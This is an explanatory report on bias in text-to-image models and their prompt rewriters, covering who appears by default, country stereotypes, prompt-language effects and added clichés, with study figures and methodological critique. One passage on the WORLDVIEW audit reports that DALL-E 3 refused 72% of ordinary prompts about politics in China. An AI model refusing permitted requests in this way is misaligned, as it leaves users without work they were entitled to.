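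The models hardly differed on ethnicity. The classifier labelled 96.4% of all the people as white. It labelled 38 of GPT's people as Black and six as Asian, but none of Gemini's 1,600 as either. Gemini's people had somewhat darker skin on average, though Balestrio thinks blush and other warm make-up on the women explains part of the difference.

Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier bias towards men, and that GPT may simply reflect its web data. He treated both systems as black boxes, so his counts can't confirm either explanation. But they do show that balancing or overcorrecting one attribute need not affect another, since the people Gemini generated skewed heavily towards women and were still almost entirely white.

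In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems, including newer ones such as GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, but their main results concern how attractive the faces look rather than who appears by default. Defaults can change with any release, so the publisher shouldn't assume that Balestrio's figures hold for later versions of either product.

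### Chores, places and objects

People also ask for pictures of someone cooking, waiting at a station or holding a guitar. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,217 neutral prompts covering 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. American crowd workers supplied the activities by describing things they had recently done. The team wrote each prompt with five openings, such as "a person" and "a colleague", and generated 40 images for each version with each of five open models from the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 families.

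A program cut the people out of each image, and a vision-language judge (a model that answers questions about images) labelled each person's apparent gender. Cutting people out keeps the background from affecting the label, so a kitchen can't make "woman" more likely. The team discarded images with no recognisable person and images that showed both men and women, and dropped a prompt for a given text-to-image model if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remained. This left about 2.3 million of the 3.2 million images.

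| Prompts about | Largest shares of women | Smallest shares of women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | baby care 88%, crafts 85% | football 2%, mowing 3% |
| Places | schools 68%, childcare 60% | car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7% |
| Objects | underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Occupations | nursing 96%, social work 90% | installers 0%, construction 1% |

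Prompts about occupations produced the most lopsided results, with many jobs shown almost entirely as one sex. Prompts about objects produced the least lopsided, most commonly about 40% women. Audits that test only occupations, as most do, therefore make the models look more polarised than they are across everyday prompts. They also miss the contrast between housework and paid work. Women appeared in 68% of pictures of laundry and 66% of dishwashing, but in 34% of pictures about regular work and 24% about making money.

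These figures also affect the publisher, because a health textbook needs pictures of patients and families as well as doctors. With these five models, women would appear in 8% of the pictures of cannabis smokers and 88% of the pictures of people looking after babies.

Nobody keeps statistics on most of these activities that could serve as a reference distribution, so Girrbach and colleagues say they can demonstrate exaggeration only for occupations, although they suspect it elsewhere. Computer gaming is a likely case. Women made up 9% of the gamers, and the team cites research that the typically male gamer is more a stereotype than a fact. The shares also cover only images in which everyone with a recognisable gender has the same one, so a picture of a man and a woman cooking together isn't counted.

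The five models largely produced women in response to the same prompts. For occupations, the correlation between any two models' rankings was at least 0.87. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones, which is another reason to doubt that general improvements in image models will make the people they show more balanced.

### Emotions and prompt languages

A single adjective can change who appears, even when it has nothing to do with sex or ethnicity. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a front-facing portrait of a person, then for the same portrait of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person. Four of the models were Western (FLUX-Schnell, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA) and four were Chinese (Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1). They generated 1,000 faces for each model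 and prompt, or 56,000 in total.

When the prompt contained no emotion word, the share of women among the faces ranged from 3% in Proteus to 95% in SANA. In six of the eight models, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old, so the models defaulted to young adults more consistently than to either sex. Older people were underrepresented compared with both the world's population and that of the model's home region.

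Adding "angry" cut the average share of faces aged 20 to 39 from 80% to 40% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 8% to 54%. Adding "disgusted" raised the share of white faces from 49% to 81% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26% to 2%. All four negative emotions increased the share of men, which averaged about 58% for neutral faces and about 74% for sad ones. This runs against a common human stereotype, since people tend to associate sadness and fear with women. "Happy" changed the faces least. If the publisher illustrated a chapter on difficult consultations with "an angry patient", it could expect many more middle-aged white men than with "a patient".

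Wei and colleagues also counted combinations of attributes, which can reveal gaps that separate counts hide. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 97.4% of the neutral faces were young (here meaning under 40), 17.2% were women and 13.9% were Black. If these attributes were unrelated, young Black women would make up

0.974 × 0.172 × 0.139 ≈ 2.3%

of the faces, or about 23 in 1,000. The model produced six. The paper reports similar shortfalls for FLUX-Schnell (19 faces where about 25 would be expected) and Qwen-Image (17 and 21), but differences that small could easily be chance. In four other models there were no young Black women at all, mostly because those models showed almost no Black people of any age or sex.

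The Chinese models did not differ consistently from the Western ones. About 90% of the faces Hunyuan-DiT generated were Asian, but most of the other Chinese models produced too many white people and too few Asian people for China's population. Wei and colleagues found that models within each group differed far more from one another than the average Chinese model did from the average Western one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the similarity between the groups, because averaging four models smooths out their opposite extremes. With only four models in each group, it supports the modest conclusion that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its defaults.

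Three of the four Chinese models showed more white faces with Chinese prompts than with English ones. In Kolors, switching from English to Chinese cut the share of women from 46.2% to 0.3%, although the Chinese prompt did not specify gender. In *BAFIS*, the share of white faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones. An audit in English may therefore be a poor guide to what people who prompt the same model in Chinese or German will get.

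### From neutral prompts to ordinary use

Neutral prompts measure defaults well, but an overall figure for a model also depends on how often people use each prompt. If u is a prompt's share of all use and p is the share of men it produces, then

overall share of men = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + u₃p₃ + …

Balestrio's figure of 70.6% men for GPT Image 1.5 is an average of four prompts, weighted equally. If 70% of users wrote "someone" and 10% wrote each of the other three, the same model would show 45% men. The equal weights were not chosen to match real use, and neither were the 20 jobs in *Newer Is Not Fairer* or the 575 occupations in the everyday-prompt study. Long official lists of occupations include many kinds of machine operators and installers, which people may rarely request in images.

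Ordinary prompts may also specify some attributes that neutral prompts leave open, which makes the defaults matter less. Many Stable Diffusion users add a negative prompt, which lists things to keep out of the picture. *Newer Is Not Fairer* cautions that adding one, like changing the guidance scale, can substantially change who appears. People also pick one picture from several, and their choices could reduce or increase the skew. A count of everything the model generated can't show which.

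The case for neutral prompts is strongest where one short phrase produces many pictures and nobody edits them individually. The medical publisher plans to work this way. It also knows how much weight to give each phrase, because it will use "a doctor at work" 900 times and "a doctor at work in Turkey" 100 times. It can test those exact phrases in the product and language it will use, without needing to know how anyone else writes prompts.

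## What appears when the prompt names a country, a culture or neither

The medical publisher's two phrases differ only in the words "in Turkey". "A doctor at work" doesn't name a place, so the model has to fill in the style of the clinic and the view from the window. Researchers have studied which places models depict in such cases and what changes when the prompt names one. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may give different figures.

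### The default place

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked people in 27 countries how well generated pictures of common things, such as houses, reflected their own surroundings. When the prompt named no country, the pictures reflected the United States best and India second. Naming the country raised ratings by an average of 1.44 points on a five-point scale for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 points for Stable Diffusion.

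In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) used five open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, to generate pictures of 36 subjects, from staple foods to brides and grooms. They made pictures of these subjects for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and then with no country in the prompt. A program grouped each model's pictures by visual similarity and scored how similarly two countries' pictures were spread across the groups, with 1 meaning an identical spread. The pictures with no country were closest to the American ones, at 0.892, and both sets looked more modern than traditional in all five models.

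The United States was the only Western country of the six, so this result can't distinguish an American default from a British or German one. The measure is also rough. China and Korea scored 0.888, almost as high, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign that the models blur neighbouring countries, but a measure that misses fine detail would also give a high score. Still, the result is consistent with the user study and with training captions, which mention the United States, Britain and Canada far more often than other places.

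Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) held three workshops with 34 people from a range of countries for *Back to the Communities*. When participants asked Google's Gemini for a "standard breakfast", it nearly always produced bacon and eggs. Some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default but objected to its always being Western. They suggested that a model could offer several settings to choose from or take the user's location into account. The first option would suit the publisher better, because its office's location is a poor guide to where its readers live.

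### What changes when the prompt names a country

Naming a country moves the pictures away from the default, but often towards a narrow idea of that country. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, developed a way to measure how narrow it is. They chose ten everyday things, including houses, cars, stoves and plates of food, and 16 countries. They used prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria" to generate 250 pictures of each thing in each country with each of four models (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and FLUX.1-dev), for a total of 160,000 pictures.

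GeoDiv evaluates each picture using a set of questions. Five language models generate questions and answers about each kind of object, such as whether a house has a flat or sloped roof, and a sixth merges their lists. The questions about the background are fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, first checks that the picture shows the detail in question, then picks one or more answers or "none of the above". It also rates how wealthy the scene looks and how well kept the main object is, each from 1 to 5.

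The answers to each question then become a diversity score:

diversity = (e^H − 1) ÷ (n − 1), where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here n is the number of possible answers, and each p is the share of pictures with that answer. e^H is the effective number of answers. If half the houses have flat roofs and half have sloped ones, e^H is 2 and the score is 1. If 90% have flat roofs, e^H is about 1.38 and the score is 0.38. If all have flat roofs, the score is 0.

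The team also scored GeoDE, a collection of real photographs taken by people around the world.

| What the questions cover | Example | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | Flat or sloped roof? | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The background | What kind of road? | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Upkeep | How worn is it, from 1 to 5? | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Wealth | How rich does the scene look, from 1 to 5? | 0.35 | slightly higher |

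The pictures for India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with average ratings of 2.31 for wealth and 3.34 for upkeep. Those for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, with averages of 3.53 and 4.30. A dirt or gravel road appeared in 77% of the car pictures for Nigeria, and a paved road in 85% of those for the United States. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were made of stone, and 89% of cooking pots were outdoors, compared with 4% of pots in the real photographs.

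Looking poor and looking uniform were separate problems. India had the lowest overall diversity of the 16 countries, but the next lowest were Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Colombia, one of the three poorest-looking countries, had the second most varied pictures. FLUX.1-dev made almost everything look well kept, with an average upkeep of 4.73 out of 5, but had the lowest overall diversity of the four models. If the publisher switched to it to avoid run-down Turkish clinics, it might get 100 pictures of similar, well-kept clinics.

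The scores depend on a debatable reference distribution. To score 1 for wealth, a country would need as many luxurious scenes as destitute ones, and no real country is like that. Even the real photographs scored only slightly higher than the generated ones, so a low wealth score is weak evidence of bias. The large gap in upkeep is better evidence. The difference between the average wealth ratings for Nigeria and Japan may be accurate, because Nigeria is poorer, but GeoDiv doesn't compare its ratings with income statistics.

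To test the judge, Basu and colleagues asked people from 14 of the countries to rate some of the pictures. The judge's ratings correlated fairly well with theirs, at 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for upkeep. But the team couldn't find raters for Turkey or Nigeria, so the check leaves out one of the three countries that looked poorest.

### Rarely pictured objects

Houses and cars exist everywhere, so a model can draw a plausible one even if it has learned little about the country. Things specific to one culture are a harder test. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 examples from 64 countries, including food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and famous people.

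Banku is a Ghanaian food that CuRe classes as a dumpling. Given the prompt "an image of banku", the model drew a bank. When "from Ghana" was added, it drew a man. It drew food only when the prompt also explained that banku is a type of dumpling, and a Ghanaian viewer said that the food looked like a generic dumpling.

Rege and colleagues measured whether a model has learned what a thing is by comparing pictures made from its name alone with pictures made from a general description. If the model has learned it, the two sets should look much the same. Pictures made from the word "pierogi" had a similarity of 0.83 to the same model's pictures of "a dumpling", while those made from "banku" had a similarity of 0.49. This method needs no real photographs, but it doesn't distinguish a good picture of banku from a good picture of some other dumpling.

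The team therefore also asked people to rate pictures of things from their own country, with three raters for each object. Raters scored how likely the pictured item was to be found in their country on a five-point scale. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 2.99, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model, averaged 2.72. When people choose the better of two pictures in general comparisons, the newer model would be expected to win about 93% of the time. So the newer model's pictures are much more appealing but only slightly more faithful to the raters' countries.

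Even these ratings are rather high, because the question was about the item in the picture, not the one named in the prompt. A picture of a bank could rate well in Ghana, where banks are easy to find, even if the prompt had named something else. When the raters judged whether the picture showed the thing named in the prompt, the averages fell to 2.53 and 2.18.

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the raters. None of those tested correlated above 0.28 with people's judgements of what could be found in their country. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the team tried as a judge, sometimes assessed details from the wrong culture favourably, such as Chinese details in a picture of a Korean festival.

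The publisher therefore faces different risks with a picture of a Turkish clinic and a picture of the food on a Turkish patient's tray. The model can draw a believable clinic based on what clinics generally look like. For an unfamiliar dish, the publisher would have to describe the food in the prompt, and someone who has eaten it should check the result.

### Editing a picture towards another country

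The publisher could also start with a good picture of a doctor and ask an image editor to make it Turkish. Seo and colleagues tested this approach with five editing models. They started with generated pictures and asked each editor five times in a row to change the image to represent, for example, a traditional house in Kenya.

After five rounds, an automatic measure of how well the pictures matched the text had risen by 0.7% on average, while human ratings had fallen by more than 40%. The ratings came from 17 people, each of whom judged only pictures of their own country.

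The human rating averages image quality and cultural fit, so it is hard to say how much of this fall was cultural. Figures in the extended version of *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) suggest that much of it was general damage from repeated editing. American pictures lost about 54% of their rating and Nigerian ones about 55%. The ratings also tracked an automatic score for looks quite closely, with a correlation of 0.78. The extended version describes FLUX.1 as the most robust editor, but its table shows the smallest loss, only about 3%, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. That loss may be small because Stable Diffusion also changed its pictures the least.

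The cultural errors are clearer in another test, where the instruction was to transform a picture into, for example, "the Nigerian style". The team judged the results of two image-editing tools by eye. Both tools kept the layout and the person's pose. They tended to show the new country through symbols and different colours, while clothes, objects and buildings changed too little or got worse. When the target was a country in Africa or Asia, people often kept their original skin tone and features. Many of the non-American versions also became drawings or paintings, while the American ones stayed photographic. The American prompts also used the word "style", so reading it as a style of art would not by itself explain this difference.

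The editors also often produced gibberish when they had to add text in the local script to a plain scene. Someone who reads the language would need to carefully check any sign in an edited image of a clinic.

### The language of the prompt

A colleague working on the publisher's Turkish edition might write the prompts in Turkish. As we have seen, changing the language can change the share of women or of white people in the images. It can also make the people and their surroundings look as if they belong to that language's culture, even when the prompt names a different one.

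*SoS* ("surface over semantics"; Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes the people shown. Its English prompts, such as "a photo of a German person", covered 171 national and cultural identities. Native speakers translated them into 13 other languages, and seven models were given every version. Because the meaning stayed the same across languages, a model that followed it perfectly would show the same kinds of people each time.

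For each picture they calculated

SoS = similarity to the named identity − similarity to the prompt language

Both similarities are between the picture and an average. For a picture of a Nigerian person requested in Finnish, the first average covers all pictures of Nigerians, whatever the prompt language, and the second covers all pictures requested in Finnish, whatever the identity. If the similarities are 0.60 and 0.68, the score is −0.08, which means the picture looks more like a typical result of a Finnish prompt than a typical picture of a Nigerian.

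Six of the seven models had a negative average score, from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for SDXL. The seventh, the multilingual model AltDiffusion, averaged +0.05. In a check with 450 pictures, the score matched people's judgements 74% of the time, and was less reliable for English.

The language of the prompt added recognisable scenery and clothes. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures for Finnish prompts had trees. More than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures for Amharic prompts had dry, sandy or bushy settings. Even AltDiffusion put saris in more than 16% of its pictures for Hindi prompts, although most of those prompts asked for people who weren't Indian. About a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures for Chinese prompts contained blood, which is harder to explain as a cultural stereotype.

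Part of the problem is probably that the models don't understand some languages well. AltDiffusion's images reflected the language of the prompt more than its meaning in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, and its developers hadn't explicitly trained it on any of the three. In two other models, the effect of the language grew stronger in the later layers of the text encoder. A model that can't understand a Finnish sentence may still detect that it is Finnish and produce the kind of image that usually accompanied Finnish text in its training data. Translating the prompt into English first should help such a model follow the meaning, but it would also bring back the defaults of English prompts.

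The influence of the prompt's language isn't always a fault. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that an image of the president's house may reasonably depend on the language of the prompt, while a medieval knight should look the same in any language. If someone asks in Turkish for "a doctor at work" and gets a Turkish clinic, the model has sensibly filled in a detail the prompt left open, much as the workshop participants wanted. But a Turkish doctor is an error when the prompt specifies a Nigerian one.

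### What people from the place notice

After their workshops, Kiden and colleagues evaluated pictures from Gemini more closely. They used 13 prompts on subjects such as breakfasts, birthdays and families, and generated three pictures per prompt for each of eight countries, 312 in total. One member of the research team and two or three other people from each country rated that country's pictures. They then discussed the pictures together.

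The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every Swiss picture but nothing demeaning in any of them. They explained that the pictures matched an idealised image that Switzerland promotes, partly to attract tourists. The Ugandan group found 60% of its pictures demeaning. Their pictures showed rural poverty and thatched huts, even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. One evaluator worried that such images would keep tourists away.

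Some errors were visible only to people with very specific knowledge. One picture of a person in Switzerland showed lederhosen from Bavaria, in southern Germany. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German-speaking one gave it 1. In several other groups, evaluators recognised clothes from their own country but said that nobody dresses so elaborately in daily life. These pictures would all meet a checklist requirement for traditional clothing.

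People from the same country also disagreed about what was offensive. Two men in the Nigerian group rated one picture positively, but the group's only woman, who was also its only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning. Agreement across all the Nigerian ratings was slightly worse than chance. Agreement was higher in the Irish and Pakistani groups, which consisted of women of similar ages, so the level of agreement may partly reflect how alike the evaluators were.

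The percentages come from only three or four people per country, mostly recruited by convenience, so they can't be used to rank Gemini's treatment of different countries. The Ugandan figure might change considerably with another group. The discussions are more useful because participants identified specific mistakes that others can then look for. They also described gaps that ratings of finished pictures can't reveal. One workshop participant, a Rohingya man from Myanmar, had tried almost every image generator and never got a picture that looked Rohingya to him.

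### When an accurate detail becomes a stereotype

Many of the Irish family pictures included alcoholic drinks, often Guinness. The objection is to the repetition, since Guinness is a real Irish drink and a single picture of an Irish family with a glass of it contains no error. One evaluator said that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink". The group laughed at the pictures and gave them fairly positive emotional ratings, but in discussion they described an accumulation of small insults, which a form that rates one picture at a time can't record. Irish participants living abroad minded more than those in Ireland, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had heard.

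A good argument for including such markers is that someone who asks for a doctor in Turkey presumably wants a picture that looks like Turkey. If the publisher removed every minaret, Turkish sign and glass of tea, its 100 Turkish pictures might look just like the other 900. The opposite risk is the set described earlier, with a minaret in 90 of the 100 pictures.

One way to decide is to compare how often the marker appears in the pictures with how often it appears in reality. If a minaret were visible from 20% of Turkish clinics, a set of 100 pictures should contain about 20 with a minaret. Chance would rarely push the number outside a range of about 12 to 28, so 90 would clearly be too many. However, nobody keeps statistics on how many clinics have a minaret in view.

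The publisher can also check, without outside figures, whether the marker depends on the subject of the picture. If minarets appear in most street scenes but hardly any operating theatres, that would suggest the model is responding to the scene. If they appear equally often in both, the model is attaching them to the word "Turkey", which is flattening. GeoDiv wouldn't detect this, because its questions deliberately avoid details that require local knowledge. Before running the check, the publisher needs people who know the country to say which markers are worth counting.

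How much a marker matters also depends on how people from the country see it, not just on how often it appears. A hundred pictures of Alpine chalets are as repetitive as a hundred of thatched huts, but the Swiss evaluators were content with their clichés and the Ugandan evaluators were not. The publisher might therefore accept 20 pictures with minarets but reject a single picture that its Turkish reviewers find demeaning. To get more variety, it could replace "in Turkey" with specific settings, such as a family practice in Izmir or a hospital ward in Ankara, as long as the prompt rewriter doesn't add minarets again.

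## How prompt revision adds stereotypes before the image is made

If the publisher's images of Turkish clinics keep including minarets, the source may be the prompt rewriter rather than the image model. The rewriter could expand "a doctor at work in Turkey" into a paragraph that mentions a minaret. An image model that follows prompts more closely would then draw the minaret more reliably.

### Why services rewrite prompts, and what users can see

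Providers rewrite prompts to add detail and to make images safer and more varied. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for businesses that used DALL-E 3 through the company's Azure cloud service, mentions all three aims. In its example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" becomes a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and snow-covered Mount Rainier. Landmarks suit a picture of a skyline, but they would be out of place in most pictures of doctors. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) found that rewriting can also make images more varied when its instructions are written for that purpose.

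Developers can often read the rewritten prompt. According to OpenAI's current guide, a language model revises prompts automatically, and the new text comes back with the image in a field called "revised_prompt". Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) write in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that website users usually see only the picture. They wanted to audit xAI's image generator too, but xAI stopped returning its rewritten prompts around March 2026.

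Users have less control over the rewriting itself. Microsoft gave its customers no way to turn it off for DALL-E 3. On OpenAI's forum, in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a user reports that adding "Do not revise my prompt" had no effect. Google let users turn the rewriter off for its Imagen models, but Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* warns that doing so may reduce image quality. It also notes that the service returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, as the publisher's two phrases do.

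### From a place name to a fixed vocabulary

To find out what rewriters add, Urman and colleagues built a set of test prompts called WORLDVIEW. They started with 280 English prompts for everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 prompts for each of 14 subjects, including work, housing, politics and religion. They then translated each prompt and added a place, so "a living room in Italy" appears in Italian. The set uses 15 languages and 31 pairings of a place with a language, which gives

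280 + (280 × 31) = 8,960 prompts

The team sent all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. OpenAI lets developers choose which language model rewrites prompts for GPT-Image, and the team chose GPT-5.4 nano. About half of its rewrites were not in English, so the team translated those back into English before comparing them. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the prompts about politics in China, compared with under 17% for English-speaking countries.

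Many of the rewrites added scenery that had little to do with the subject. GPT-Image's rewriter put "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings. DALL-E 3's rewrite of "an opposition politician in Australia" added the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground.

The markedness score measures how much the rewritten text changes when the prompt names a place. A program turns each rewrite into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated:

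markedness = 1 − similarity(rewrite without a place, rewrite with a place)

If the rewrites of "a living room" and "a living room in Italy" have a similarity of 0.70, the markedness is 0.30.

The United States had the lowest average markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3. The rewriters' default place is therefore closest to the United States, much like the default in the images Seo and colleagues studied.

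High markedness isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland should differ from one with no stated location. The comparison also favours English-speaking countries, because the prompts without a place were in English, so the Finnish prompts differed from them in both place and language. But word choice seems to depend mainly on the place. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten most distinctive words for India were the same for English and Hindi prompts.

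The flattening score checks whether a rewriter keeps using the same few words for a place, whatever the prompt is about. The program lists the words that the rewriter added, leaves out place names, and identifies distinctive words, which are common in rewrites for one place and rare in rewrites for others. The score is the average of two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence is the share of distinctive words among the different words added for that place. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Suppose a rewriter adds 1,000 different words to the 280 prompts about a country, and 200 of those words are distinctive. Prevalence is then 0.20. If 252 of the 280 rewrites contain at least one of the top ten, spread is 0.90, and the flattening score is 0.55.

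GPT-Image's rewrites of Swedish prompts about Finland had the highest score in the study. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three systems, whether the prompts were in German, French or Italian. In the Swiss and Nordic cases, only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of rewrites. Rewriters added snow, pines and birches to Finnish prompts about advertising, politics and family life. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

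Spread is the more informative half of the score, because a rewriter that used hundreds of specifically Egyptian things would have a high prevalence despite its broad vocabulary. The paper treats a place as flattened only if both halves are high, but their average can be high because of spread alone, as it was for Switzerland.

Urman and colleagues then read the lists of distinctive words and judged whether the words were stereotypes. Egypt's included "pyramid", "sphinx", "pharaonic" and "hieroglyph", and Mexico's included "sombrero", "mariachi", "cactus" and "tacos". These lists somewhat overstate the problem because the method selects words that set a place apart, so even a careful rewriter's list for Egypt would include words like "pyramid". The appearance of such words in prompts about unrelated subjects is better evidence of stereotyping. The systems also differ. GPT-Image's top ten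 words for Mexico include "talavera", a type of painted pottery, but not "sombrero" or "mariachi".

A prompt rewriter can also introduce factual errors. "Lederhosen", which are Bavarian, is among Imagen's ten most distinctive words for Switzerland in both French and Italian. Swiss evaluators had noticed lederhosen in a picture made by another Google model, Gemini, so this kind of mistake could begin in the rewritten prompt.

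Turkey isn't in WORLDVIEW, but "minaret" is in GPT-Image's top ten for Morocco. The publisher can check its own Turkish images by counting how many of their 100 revised prompts mention a minaret. It shouldn't rely on the published scores, because providers have been retiring the systems that Urman and colleagues tested. OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 3's shutdown for 12 May 2026 (*Deprecation Reminder*) and GPT-Image-1.5's for 1 December. Google scheduled Imagen's for 17 August at the earliest (*Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*).

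### Testing whether the rewritten text is the cause

In the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of the images were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. This overlap doesn't show where the stereotypes came from, because a model that drew a pyramid after receiving the word "pyramid" might have drawn one without it.

Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites to two open models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. They kept all other settings the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of images would come from the wording of the prompts. The language a prompt is written in can also change the image, so they used only English prompts, which were about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model then described every image, and the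 team searched the descriptions for distinctive words.

| Word in the description | FLUX.2, original prompt | FLUX.2, rewritten prompt | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Union", as in Union Jack (UK) | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| "Decker", as in double-decker (UK) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| "Desert" (Australia) | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |

This is strong evidence that rewriting can cause stereotypes, because the same model generated both versions. Some other words that became more common, such as "sunset" and "horizon", have little to do with culture and probably reflect a general tendency towards dramatic pictures.

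The average flattening score, calculated from the image descriptions, rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the rise in SDXL and 80% in FLUX.2, where the American score hardly changed. These scores can't be averages of two shares, because some countries score above 1. They may be sums, so they shouldn't be compared with the scores for the rewritten prompts, which reach only 0.55.

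Markedness also rose, but this is weaker evidence of stereotyping because any added detail, clichéd or not, can make a picture differ more from the default. In FLUX.2, the typical increase was largest for the United States, which the rewriter had flattened least.

India was a partial exception. Both image models already produced Indian markers, including bindis, dhotis and curry, from the original prompts. The rewriter added different ones, such as marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. The word "unpaved" appeared in 6.7% of the descriptions of SDXL's Indian images made from the original prompts, but in none for the rewritten prompts. If the publisher turned off its rewriter, it might therefore replace one set of stereotypes with another.

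Urman and colleagues ran a smaller test on Switzerland to separate the effect of rewriting from that of language. They compared prompts in German, French or Italian with the same prompts in English and with rewrites of the English versions. Changing the language mostly introduced unrelated words into the descriptions, such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while rewriting introduced "lederhosen" and "fondue". This makes it more likely that rewriting has a similar effect elsewhere, but the team didn't run the test for Finland, Egypt or Mexico. All the rewrites came from one system, and another language model might add fewer or different clichés.

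### Hidden instructions and the people in the picture

Rewriting a prompt can also determine who appears in the image. In one of WORLDVIEW's examples, Imagen rewrote "a couple" as a man with short, dark hair and a woman with long, flowing brown hair, on a beach at sunset. Nearly all of 100 images generated from that text would show a man and a woman.

A language model can influence who appears in an image even if it never writes a new prompt. FLUX.2 has no separate rewriting step in the test above, but it uses a language model to encode the prompt. That model has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this kind of design affects who appears.

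Their benchmark, COMPBIAS, contains 1,024 prompts, made from 256 occupations at four levels of detail:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Occupation only | "an accountant" |
| One attribute added | "male accountant" |
| An activity added as well | "a male accountant is preparing financial reports" |
| Occupation expanded by a language model | a long description of an accountant at a desk |

They generated ten images per prompt with each of eight models. Four models use large language models to process the prompt (SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2). The other four use older kinds of text encoder (two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1). A vision-language judge labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and the team ignored any attribute that the prompt had specified. Their bias score is the distance from equal shares, divided by the largest possible distance. If there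 are only two groups and p is one group's percentage, then

bias = |p − 50| ÷ 50

A 50:50 split scores 0, a 90:10 split scores 0.8, and a set with only one group scores 1.

The models with large language models had higher average scores, meaning more skew, at all four levels of detail, and they also matched their prompts better. But the difference between the two types is modest. When a second judge, InternVL3, labelled images from six of the models, the four with older encoders scored between 0.81 and 0.84, while the two with language models, SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image, scored 0.86 and 0.87. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext, one of the older designs, scored higher than SANA1.5. The models also differ in their training images and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

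Removing the system prompt from a single model is a fairer test, because everything else stays the same. Park and colleagues found that this weakened the link between occupations and gender in the encoded prompts. To inspect the encoded prompts, they also had the language model turn them back into words. The resulting text often gave a neutral occupation a gender when the system prompt was present, but did so much less often when it was removed.

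The images changed far less. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA1.5. SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly. System prompts therefore influence the encoded text, but most of the bias in these images must come from elsewhere, such as the training images or what the language model learned before it received any instructions.

Park and colleagues also report that the decoded text and the images agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. They treat this as a sign that assumptions pass from text to image, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two would agree by chance. If 80% of both the texts and the images depicted men and the rest women, unrelated texts and images would agree on gender 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

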